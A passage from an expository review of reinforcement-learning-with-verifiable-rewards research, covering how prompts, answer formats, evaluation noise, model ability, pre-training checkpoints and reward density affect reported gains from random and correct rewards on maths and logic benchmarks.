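The gap between 49.4% and 64.3% comes mostly from using different prompts. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts, including the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used. They also recorded how often their software could find a final answer in the output.

| Prompt | Content apart from the question | MATH-500 score | Outputs with a readable answer |
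|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | before the question: reason step by step and box the answer | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem" | a label that marks the question as a maths problem | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | detailed instructions for the last line | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | after the question: reason step by step and box the answer | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Placeholder | "lorem ipsum" text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

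Shao and colleagues got 61.6% when they used the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the prompt accounts for about 12 of the 15 points between the two baselines. Neither group seems to have made a measurement error. The default and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts contain the same instruction, but the default puts it in the system message, a block of text before the user's turn, while SimpleRL-Zoo puts it after the question. Putting it after the question raises the score by almost 14 points.

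Shao and colleagues generated the placeholder text with a standard typesetting tool and made it about as long as the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues. They warn that randomly picked text does not always help, so the 19.4-point rise comes from a prompt that happened to work well. Still, the model reached that score without any change to its weights. A model trained on random rewards answers only ten more of the 500 questions correctly than the untrained model does with the placeholder text. Most of the 21.4-point gain therefore cannot count as evidence of new ability, because the untrained model could already solve nearly as many problems.

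The placeholder and the random rewards may still change different things in the model. They could improve its answers to different questions, and Shao and colleagues do not report a question-by-question comparison.

### How answer format changes a score

A test program has to find a model's final answer before checking it, so a model that learns to put its answers in the format the program reads will score higher without solving anything new. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models trained with correct rewards on mathematics. On one multiple-choice science question, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B gave its answer, B, in an ordinary sentence. The trained model also chose B but put the letter in \boxed{}. A program that read only boxes counted the trained model's answer but missed the untrained model's. Across 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points when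 the program read only boxes and 9.8 points when it read both forms in the same outputs.

Lyu repeated the comparison on three multiple-choice tests with four pairs of untrained and trained 7B models. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when the same program read both answer formats, so 82% of the reported gain came from a change in format. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the answers instead.

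On MATH-500 and GSM8K, however, Lyu found almost no effect of this kind. Among outputs in which the program could find an answer, 96% to 97% contained a box, both before and after training. Misplaced answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the random-reward gain on MATH-500. Most of the 21.1% of outputs that Shao and colleagues could not read under the default prompt probably had no final answer.

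A missing answer can have several causes:

- **Length limits.** Software stops the model after a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a solution. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions.
- **Repetition.** A model that keeps repeating itself, as the Qwen2.5-Math models tend to, can use up its tokens first.
- **Failure to stop.** Almost all outputs of the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens in Lyu's tests. This is a likely reason for its 3.0% on MATH-500, since Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scores 57.5%.

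Training a model to finish its answers makes it more useful without necessarily improving its reasoning. If the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unreadable outputs under the default prompt had been correct as often as its readable ones (62.6%), its score would have been about 13 points higher. Readability explains much less of the placeholder prompt's effect. That prompt raised the share of readable outputs by only 5.2 percentage points, which could add at most about five points to the score. The other 14 or so points must come from better answers.

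The chat template may be part of the reason. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official template considerably lowered the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general 7B model. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly adapts Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the template and brings its scores back to what they were without one. This is plausible because a pre-trained model has seen relatively little text in the template's format.

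### Noise in small tests

Some published gains are also too small to separate from chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on a 40-question AMC test. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computers changed one model's AIME score by 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

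Noise of this kind cannot explain the main random-reward result. The standard deviation between runs of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 0.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 points on AIME 2024. Averaging eight attempts, as Shao and colleagues do, would reduce the AIME figure to about 1.3 points, far less than the 10.2-point gain they report for random rewards. The prompt is a bigger problem because it shifts every run in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove its effect.

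Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards. On AIME 2024, these scored between 22.7% and 30.7%, compared with 20.7% for the base model. On AIME 2025, they scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, compared with 8.7%. Gains can therefore shrink on the newer exam with correct rewards as well as with random ones.

A later position paper, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), adds two ways to overstate a gain. Researchers may give the trained and untrained models different budgets at test time, or training may turn abstentions into confident answers. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that sometimes declines to answer.

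### How much survives a fair comparison

Chandak and colleagues compared trained models tested under one set of conditions with untrained models tested under another. The same reader pointed out that a better test might add 15 points to every score, leaving the gains as large as before. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be better to retest every model the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

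The results of Hochlehnert and colleagues make it unlikely that better test conditions raise every score equally. The three models they retested scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the untrained model. Shao and colleagues reached 78.5% with ground-truth rewards under the default prompt. If better conditions added 15 points to every score, similar trained models should score above 90% when properly tested. More likely, a good prompt helps the untrained model a lot and the trained one only a little. The gain from correct rewards would then be about 14 points, roughly half the reported figure.

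Shao and colleagues reply that their findings hold under other prompts. They repeated the training with each of the five prompts, for ground-truth, format and random rewards, and report that runs with the default, "Math Problem" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores. This supports the view that training can make up for a poor prompt, but it also supports Chandak and colleagues, because a run that starts 13.8 points higher and ends at the same score gains 13.8 points less. For random rewards, similar final scores would mean a gain of roughly 8 points with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt after a full run, or 2 points at step 150, about where these runs stopped.

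Chen and colleagues found gains with a prompt that asks for a boxed answer, but these gains are weaker evidence against this view than they first appear. The default Qwen prompt also asks for a box, yet about a fifth of the outputs had no readable answer. The successful runs by Chen and colleagues ended at about 70%, close to what the placeholder achieves without training.

The 65.6% starting score of Chen and colleagues' Llama model may also be too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a much smaller Qwen model, also trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, at 84.9% with a limit of 32,768 tokens. If Chen and colleagues set a much lower limit, random rewards may have helped the Llama model mainly by making it finish sooner.

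For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a reasonable estimate is that random rewards add between 2 and 7 points to the untrained model's score with a good prompt, compared with 10 to 14 for correct rewards. The random-reward figure could be too low, because the trained model might also do better with another prompt. The Spurious Rewards team has since released trained models, so researchers can now test the trained and untrained models with the best prompt for each.

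## The view that the starting model's ability decides

Better prompts shrink the gains from random rewards, but they don't explain why only some models gain. The difference may depend on how good the model already is at the task. Chen and colleagues argue that a stronger model loses less when random rewards mislabel its answers. Mao and colleagues found that two models with the same score can respond very differently to training, which they think depends on what a model can nearly do. Wu, Wang and colleagues judge a model by what it can solve in several attempts.

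### The cost of mislabelled answers

Chen and colleagues noticed that weaker models gained less from random rewards, and that training curves were smoother for models near 70% accuracy than for models near 50%. To explain both observations, they count the reward errors in a group of G rollouts, n of them correct, when a fair coin flip decides each reward. On average, half of the correct rollouts receive no reward and half of the wrong ones receive one.

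For each correct rollout, they take the reward minus the group's mean, which is the advantage before division by the standard deviation. With a correct checker, these differences add up to n(1 − n/G) over the correct rollouts. The *damage* is the amount by which the coin's total falls short of this ideal. Its average and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{damage})=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

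For groups of 16 rollouts, the formulas give these values:

| Correct rollouts | Total with a correct checker | Average damage from a coin | Standard deviation of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

The damage falls by more than half as the number of correct rollouts rises from 8 to 14, and Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards. But the formula is symmetric. A model with 2 correct rollouts loses as much as one with 14, so very weak models should do as well as very strong ones.

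A more serious problem is that the average damage always equals the total signal that a correct checker would have given. The coin therefore leaves an average signal of zero whatever the model's accuracy, as its symmetry already implies. A strong model loses little because its group of answers would have provided little signal even with a correct checker. This explains why a model learns less from random rewards than from correct ones, but it gives no reason for accuracy to rise.

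Chen and colleagues also argue that the kind of damage changes as models improve. For strong models, more of it comes from groups in which withheld rewards outnumber undeserved ones, and they count this in the strong model's favour. But a group with 14 correct rollouts nearly always has more withheld rewards because it has more correct rollouts to mislabel. On average, seven rewards are withheld, each doing 0.125 of damage, and one is undeserved, doing 0.875. The two kinds of mistake therefore do equal damage on average, and this holds for any number of correct rollouts.

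The variance is largest when half the rollouts are correct, which fits the rougher training curves near 50% accuracy. The formula accounts for how much a run fluctuates, but not for whether it ends higher than it started.

### Gains and failures in other models

The experiments support the link with ability better than the formula does. Ordinary Llama models had not benefited from random rewards, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, was much better at mathematics and did benefit. Chen and colleagues found that it gained 11 points without clipping and about as much with it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains.

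A further experiment used harder training questions, taken from past AIME problems. Over 20 passes through them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated but improved little. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse. The distilled Llama model and the much larger QwQ-32B improved steadily in the early passes on the same problems. The 7B model can therefore be strong enough for one set of questions but too weak for a harder set.

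These models also differ in the length of their reasoning, not just in accuracy. The distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B write long chains of reasoning, and Chen and colleagues limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens, so some of the gains may come from more responses finishing within the limit.

The results are also weaker evidence against leaked test questions than Chen and colleagues suggest. Their appendix calls the Llama and QwQ families uncontaminated, but their main text says that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The failure of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is better evidence, because that model may have seen the same leaked questions as the 7B model. But it doesn't rule out leakage, since a smaller model may remember less.

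### How well the model and the task match

Wu, Wang and colleagues call a model's existing proficiency on a task *model-task alignment*. They measure it before training by pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with low single-attempt accuracy can therefore still be well aligned with a task if it solves many of the problems occasionally.

Their hypothesis is that weak or wrong supervision works only where the match is already strong. They tested it with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics and on several collections of logic tasks:

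- SynLogic has 35 types of computer-generated puzzle.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) consists of tasks that take several steps of reasoning.
- The Counterfactual category of KOR-Bench, like its Operation category, is one that neither model had seen, according to their partial-prompt test.

For mathematics they trained on DeepScaleR, and for all the logic tests they trained on an easy set of SynLogic puzzles.

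| Model | Test | Match | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | strong | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Counterfactual | strong | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Counterfactual | strong | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH-500 | weak | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SynLogic | weak | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% |
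| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SynLogic | weak | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BBH | weak | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BBH | weak | 38.6% | 49.1% | 32.1% |

Correct rewards helped in every row. Random rewards helped in the three rows with a strong match and hurt performance in four of the five with a weak match. They also helped both models on the Operation questions, another strong match. Qwen's gain of 8.7 points on SynLogic does not fit the hypothesis, nor does its loss of 4.4 points on Counterfactual questions when the rewards favoured wrong answers.

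The score before training does not predict these results. Qwen started at 45.2% on BBH and lost 12.5 points, whereas it started at 27.2% on the Operation questions and nearly doubled its score. Pass@k may separate the two tests better, but Wu, Wang and colleagues give no cut-off between strong and weak in their main text, so it is hard to know how firmly the hypothesis would have predicted each result.

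The logic results also fit poorly with the account of mislabelled answers. Early in training, the models often failed every SynLogic puzzle in a batch. The damage formula gives almost no loss when n is at or near zero, so it doesn't explain why this training helped Qwen on one test and harmed it on another.

Other kinds of weak supervision showed a similar pattern. Training on a single selected problem with its correct answer raised Qwen's MATH-500 score to 65.2%, but training on a single logic problem left its SynLogic score at 0.8%. Training only on wrong rollouts, by making them less likely, brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500 but did not improve its SynLogic score. Training only on correct rollouts improved both scores, raising SynLogic to 24.8%.

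Test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards agreement with the majority answer, raised the Operation scores by 28.4 points for Qwen and 23.2 for Llama but barely changed either model's SynLogic score. However, it added 8.7 points to Llama's MATH-500 score despite the weak match, so the division is not strict.

Training on a single logic problem could still produce narrow gains. Wu, Wang and colleagues picked two puzzles that the models solved in one to five of 16 attempts. With training, the models soon solved these reliably and improved on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

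### Two models trained on the same answers

Comparisons between Qwen and Llama can't isolate the effect of the starting model's ability, because the two families differ in many other ways. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing checkpoints (saved versions) of a single model, OLMo 2 7B.

Most of the experiments used 1,000 generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, with 200 kept for testing. The original weights stayed frozen, and only a small set of added weights was trained. Each run made 500 updates, each using four rollouts for one question. Clipping could have had only a small effect, because in the main experiments a token's probability ratio left the clipping range in only about 0.24% of updates.

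In their most direct test of ability, Mao and colleagues used one checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. The second had been trained on only about 0.13% more text. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on both sets, with the same coin tosses. They repeated each combination 16 times.

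| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before | Average gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

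The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one, whichever checkpoint's rollouts they trained on. Both trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so the number of mislabelled answers cannot explain the difference. The quality of the rollouts may still matter, because both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's rollouts. Mao and colleagues accept this and point out that the experiment does not refute the theory of Chen and colleagues, which concerns models that train on their own fresh rollouts.

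The averages in the second row depend heavily on one run. The best of the 16 runs gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average, slightly less than the earlier checkpoint's average. The fourth row is much more convincing, because its average gain would still be nearly 12 points without its best run.

The two checkpoints also differ in their training data. OLMo 2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training questions and other problems in that style. The model could not have memorised the newly generated test problems, but it had recently learned how such problems work.

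### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use the word *reachability* for how far a given model can improve under stated limits on the training method, the information supplied and the training budget. If θ₀ is the starting model, B the budget and J the score, they define it as

$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\ \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here 𝔄 is the set of allowed training procedures, and 𝒜_B(θ₀; U) is the model that procedure 𝒜 produces within the budget. U stands for all the chance events in training, such as the order of the questions and the coin tosses. Each procedure has an average final score over these chance events, and "sup" is the highest of these averages (strictly, the lowest value that none of them exceeds). The reachable gain is that value minus the starting score.

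For the study of random rewards, the allowed procedures are those that do not use correct answers to train the model, choose a run, or decide when to stop. Random-reward training is one such procedure, so its average gain is a lower bound on the reachable gain. A poor result with random rewards does not show that a model has low reachability, because another allowed procedure might work better.

Random-reward reachability can describe the difference between two models, but it is harder to explain that difference with it. Researchers have to run the training to measure reachability, so saying that a model improved because its reachability was high only restates the result. Pass@k is easier to use for prediction because it can be measured without training. Mao and colleagues leave how random rewards affect pass@k to future work.

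### Three stages during pre-training

Mao and colleagues compared random rewards with correct ones across 37 OLMo 2 checkpoints and divided the model's development into three stages. They illustrated each stage with one checkpoint.

| Stage | Training before the checkpoint | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
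| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion more, from mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

A low starting score can be misleading. The receptive checkpoint solved only one problem in 40 before training with correct rewards and four in five afterward. Two earlier checkpoints, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, both started at 3.5%, but the later one had gained something that this score did not show. Correct rewards raised the average of four runs to 5.3% at the first checkpoint and 31.1% at the second.

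The evidence for an "autodidactic", or self-taught, stage is weaker. Of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the one in the table had the largest average gain. At four of the 12, random rewards lowered the average score, by up to 11.8 points. Across all 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints, the average rose from 18.5% to 22.2%, but 55 runs ended below their checkpoint's starting score. These results make it less surprising that Shao and colleagues saw no gain from random rewards in the finished OLMo 2 7B.

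Mao and colleagues say that the order of the stages follows from a proof that training with correct rewards improves a model at least as much as training with random ones. But their inequality compares random rewards only with other procedures that use no correct answers, so it does not establish the order, which is an observation about these models.

In the tests so far, two other model families fit this view. The last of four SmolLM2 1.7B checkpoints responded well to correct rewards but hardly at all to random ones. For OLMo 3 7B, random rewards lowered the average score of checkpoints from the end of pre-training and early in mid-training. They raised the score of the checkpoint taken after 100 billion tokens of mid-training from 30.0% to 47.7%.

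Mao and colleagues saw a similar order with supervised fine-tuning, which uses neither clipping nor advantages. Training on full solutions worked at earlier checkpoints than training on solutions with the numbers hidden. But they had to recover these results from an old chart, without scores for individual runs, and could not confirm that the conditions matched.

### Average runs and best runs

The most striking scores come from the best of several runs and are weak evidence of what random rewards usually do. After 50 billion tokens of mid-training, the best of eight runs reached 23.5%. When Mao and colleagues added 24 more runs from the same checkpoint, the best reached 78.0%. The average across runs rose only from 13.8% to 14.0%, well below the checkpoint's starting score of about 20.5%.

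A researcher also needs correct answers to find the best run, so choosing it by its score on a test with known answers introduces information about correctness that random rewards don't supply during training. Mao and colleagues prove that a choice among N finished models can convey at most log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight models. This does not limit the size of the improvement, because one bit is enough to pick a very good model over a useless one.

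Labels had also influenced the earlier choice of learning rate and one other setting, which relied partly on an exploratory set of 1,224 runs with labeled tests. The definition of reachability excludes choices made with labels and uses the average score, so the best run does not measure it.

None of the 200 random-reward runs from pre-training checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, compared with 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints. Another 20 of the 96 reached 50% at some point but finished below it. Small random changes to the weights could therefore turn some mid-training checkpoints into good arithmetic solvers, but never did so for the pre-training checkpoints.

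The theory of random updates allows for such differences between checkpoints. Let g be the random direction of an update, η its size and f any smooth measure of the model's behaviour. If g averages zero, the average change in f after one update is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\; C\big)$$

where C, the covariance of g, describes how far and in which directions the updates scatter, and ∇²f describes how f curves. In one dimension, a step to the left and an equal step to the right cancel if f is a straight line. If the line bends upwards, the average of the two results is higher than the starting point, and if it bends downwards, the average is lower. Both C and the curvature depend on the model, so random rewards can help one checkpoint and harm another without carrying any information about the answers. Mao and colleagues offer this as an intuition only,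 because test accuracy is not a smooth quantity and their optimiser also transforms the updates.

### Better arithmetic or different output

Some of the improvement may have little to do with arithmetic. Mao and colleagues asked the models to put the final answer on a separate line after four hash signs, but their main scoring program also accepted answers elsewhere in the text and, as a last resort, took the last number. When they accepted only the requested format, all 15 runs that had ended at 50% or higher fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The trained models were giving the right numbers but had not learned to put them in the requested format.

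The lenient program can also give a model too low a score before training. Some checkpoints answered the question and then invented another, so the program could take a number from the wrong problem. For OLMo 3 at the end of pre-training, cutting off each output where a new question seemed to begin raised the untrained score from 15.5% to 53%. A model with this fault could improve greatly just by learning to stop. The size of this effect is unknown because Mao and colleagues had not kept the trained models' complete outputs and so could not cut them in the same way.

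They acknowledge that random rewards may only teach the model a more reliable way to produce its answers. The problems a checkpoint can "nearly do" would then include those it already solves but for which it doesn't present the answer properly.

### Prompts made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the model needs real problems to train on. They took the checkpoint with 50 billion tokens of mid-training and trained it with random rewards in five conditions. The first used the original questions, the second used the same questions with their words shuffled, and the third used unrelated questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The fourth replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the fifth, the whole prompt consisted of random tokens. They tested all the resulting models on real arithmetic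 problems.

| Training prompt | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and original questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and shuffled questions | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
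| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, one run on random tokens rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while every run without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The weights changed by a similar amount in both conditions, so a lack of training does not explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the prompt must give the model some idea of the task, even if it contains no problem to solve. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

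However, training with the instruction and random tokens lowered the average score by three points, and twice as many runs collapsed as made large gains. The instruction seems to have made the outcomes more variable in both directions rather than improving them overall. This is probably because it led the model to write something like a maths solution, so the random updates affected tokens that the model also uses on the test. With random tokens alone, the updates probably affected unrelated text.

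Runs on real questions had the lowest average, and nearly half of them collapsed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that random rewards generally help a model use what it knows, at least at this checkpoint.

### Code and invented facts

The average gains look weaker still outside arithmetic. Mao and colleagues tested programming with MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed all its tests. At four mid-training checkpoints, the model started between 0% and 7%, and every run with correct rewards reached between 16.5% and 27%. With random rewards, the best run reached 19%, but the average gain never exceeded about 2.4 points. At the checkpoint that started at 7%, the average fell to 4.8%.

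They also invented facts about people and cities and asked the model to look up answers in them. Some questions took one step, such as where a person lives, and others took two, such as where a person's teacher lives. There were four cities, so guessing would score 25%. Training with correct rewards began to work much earlier in pre-training on this task than in arithmetic. After 462 billion tokens of pre-training, the model scored 3.0% before reinforcement learning, and both runs with correct rewards ended at about 97%.

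Random rewards did considerable harm on this task during mid-training, although the best runs again looked impressive.

| Mid-training before the checkpoint | Score before | Average with random rewards | Best run with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 55.0% | 18.2% | 81.0% |
| 13 billion tokens | 66.0% | 39.8% | 79.5% |
| 26 billion tokens | 49.5% | 18.4% | 35.0% |
| 50 billion tokens | 46.5% | 39.4% | 81.0% |

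The checkpoint with 13 billion tokens of mid-training already answered two thirds of the questions correctly, and training with correct rewards raised this to 99%. By both measures it was a strong candidate to benefit from random rewards, but they lowered its score by 26 points on average. The training settings were very different from those of Chen and colleagues, with smaller groups and a much higher learning rate, which may have made the updates more destructive. Even so, a model's ability on a task is not enough to predict that random rewards will improve it.

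## How much prior probability is needed, and whether finer rewards can replace it

Training with correct rewards also depends on the prior, but more predictably. A model has to write a good answer before a checker can reward it. How often the model has to write one depends on how long training lasts and whether the reward gives credit for partial progress.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is the total prior probability of good answers. The pass@k formula, with k = 16, gives the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one good answer.

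| Probability of a good answer | Groups of 16 with at least one | Average wait for such a group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 625 groups |
| 0.48% | 7% | 13 groups |
| 3.52% | 44% | 2.3 groups |
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 groups |

Progress speeds up once it starts. A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about +3.87, so the update makes that answer more likely and the next success comes sooner. Training can therefore look useless for a long time before it works. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard training problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable.

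Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define coverage more precisely in *The Coverage Principle*. They compare the model π̂ with a source of good answers π, and measure how often the model gives one of those answers a probability at least N times too low:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here x is a question and y is an answer drawn from the good source. Suppose the source gives a particular solution 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 100, so the solution counts as missing when N is 50 but not when N is 200. Despite the name, a low value means good coverage.

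This quantity determines how well Best-of-N works. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that with about N samples, it falls short of the good source by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. They have no such proof for GRPO and note only that researchers think it needs some form of coverage.

The coverage principle is a claim about pre-training. Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, which can be misleading about rare answers. Suppose the answer to a question is "no" 99.9% of the time and "yes" otherwise, and the training data happen to contain only "no". A model that learns never to answer "yes" has an infinite average penalty, yet it misses only 0.1% of the answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that next-token training tends to produce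 good coverage even where the average penalty gives no useful guarantee. The training data must still contain good answers reasonably often.

### Raising and suppressing the prior

Clay and colleagues tested how much coverage RLVR needs by changing the prior. The model's task was to write the film quotation "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get" exactly. They raised the probability of this target in one version of each model by fine-tuning it on film quotations, 20% of which were the target. They trained another version away from the target until it never appeared. An output containing the exact quotation earned a reward between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much other text came with it, and any other output earned zero.

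The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation.

| Model | Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | raised | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | unmodified | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | raised | 42.8% | 100% |

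All four suppressed models stayed at zero. The best evidence comes from the pairs of rows for the same model, where the raised version succeeded and the unmodified one did not, because model size can't explain that difference. Size alone was not enough, since the largest model failed completely when its prior was zero.

The results don't establish a minimum probability. Clay and colleagues count the unmodified Qwen3 1.7B as a failure, but its success rate rose about twentyfold and might have kept rising with more steps. Qwen2 7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps. A model with a low prior may just need a longer run, unless the first success would take too long to be practical.

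### Credit for near misses

A *sparse* reward, like the one for the exact quotation, scores only complete success. A *dense* reward also gives credit for partial progress. Clay and colleagues built a dense reward from the Levenshtein distance D, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If n is the length of the longer text, the reward is

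$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{D}{n}\right)$$

The quotation has 68 characters. A model that stops after "chocolates" is 36 characters short and earns 1 − 36/68, or 0.47, whereas the sparse reward would be 0. Failed rollouts can now earn different rewards, so the model can learn from a group even when no rollout succeeds.

With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3 1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2 1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. But Qwen3 8B, which had no successes in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero, as did the suppressed models. The reward probably failed for these models because closeness in spelling is a poor guide to the right words. Many unrelated English sentences share letters with the quotation, so a small change that improves the match may not lead towards it.

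Dense rewards can also weaken the incentive to take the last step to an exact match. Writing "you're" with an apostrophe still earns 0.99 under the dense reward, but zero under the sparse one. Clay and colleagues suggest this is why the version of Qwen3 1.7B with a raised prior produced the exact quotation less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

### Credit for each step of a solution

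Their other experiment used Problem 4 from AIME 2025, which is to count the integer pairs (x, y) that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, with both x and y between −100 and 100. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so either 3x = −2y or 4x = 3y. The first equation has 67 solutions in that range and the second has 51. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

The sparse reward gave 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model read each rollout and looked for five steps:

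| Step | Credit |
|---|---|
| Start on a workable approach, such as factorising | 0.05 |
| Derive the correct relations between x and y | 0.05 |
| Apply the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Count the solutions correctly in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtract the pair (0, 0) that appears twice | 0.25 |

A final answer of 117 earned a reward of 1 regardless of the steps. The answer 118, which comes from forgetting the last step, earned 0.6, as much as all five steps together. Later steps earned more than earlier ones, to keep the model from learning only the easy early steps. The reward fell by 0.3 if the model reasoned in loops and by 0.5 if it did not box its answer.

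Suppose eight rollouts all miss the correct answer, 117. Under the sparse reward they all score the same, so every advantage is zero. Under the dense reward, four earn 0.05, three earn 0.20 and one earns 0.35, and GRPO would give them advantages of about −0.90, +0.54 and +1.98 respectively. The model can then learn to count one case correctly before it has ever reached the answer.

Clay and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this one problem and tested each with 128 samples.

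| Prior | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the sparse reward raised the number of correct samples from 5 to 13, which sampling noise could almost explain, while the dense reward raised it to 118.

The unmodified model's prior on the AIME problem was slightly higher than the 3.52% prior from which Qwen2 7B learned the quotation almost perfectly with a sparse reward. A similar prior was therefore enough to learn the quotation but not the AIME problem. One difference is that the quotation can be written in only one way, so each success makes the same text more likely. Correct solutions to the AIME problem can take many forms, and rewarding one may do little to make the others more likely.

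The suppressed model never answered 117, but its average reward under the dense scheme rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that it relearned the intermediate steps, but the average is also consistent with the model having only learned to answer 118. Either way, partial credit brought the model close to the answer but did not get it to write 117, which earlier training had taught it to avoid.

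### Whether training goes beyond the base model

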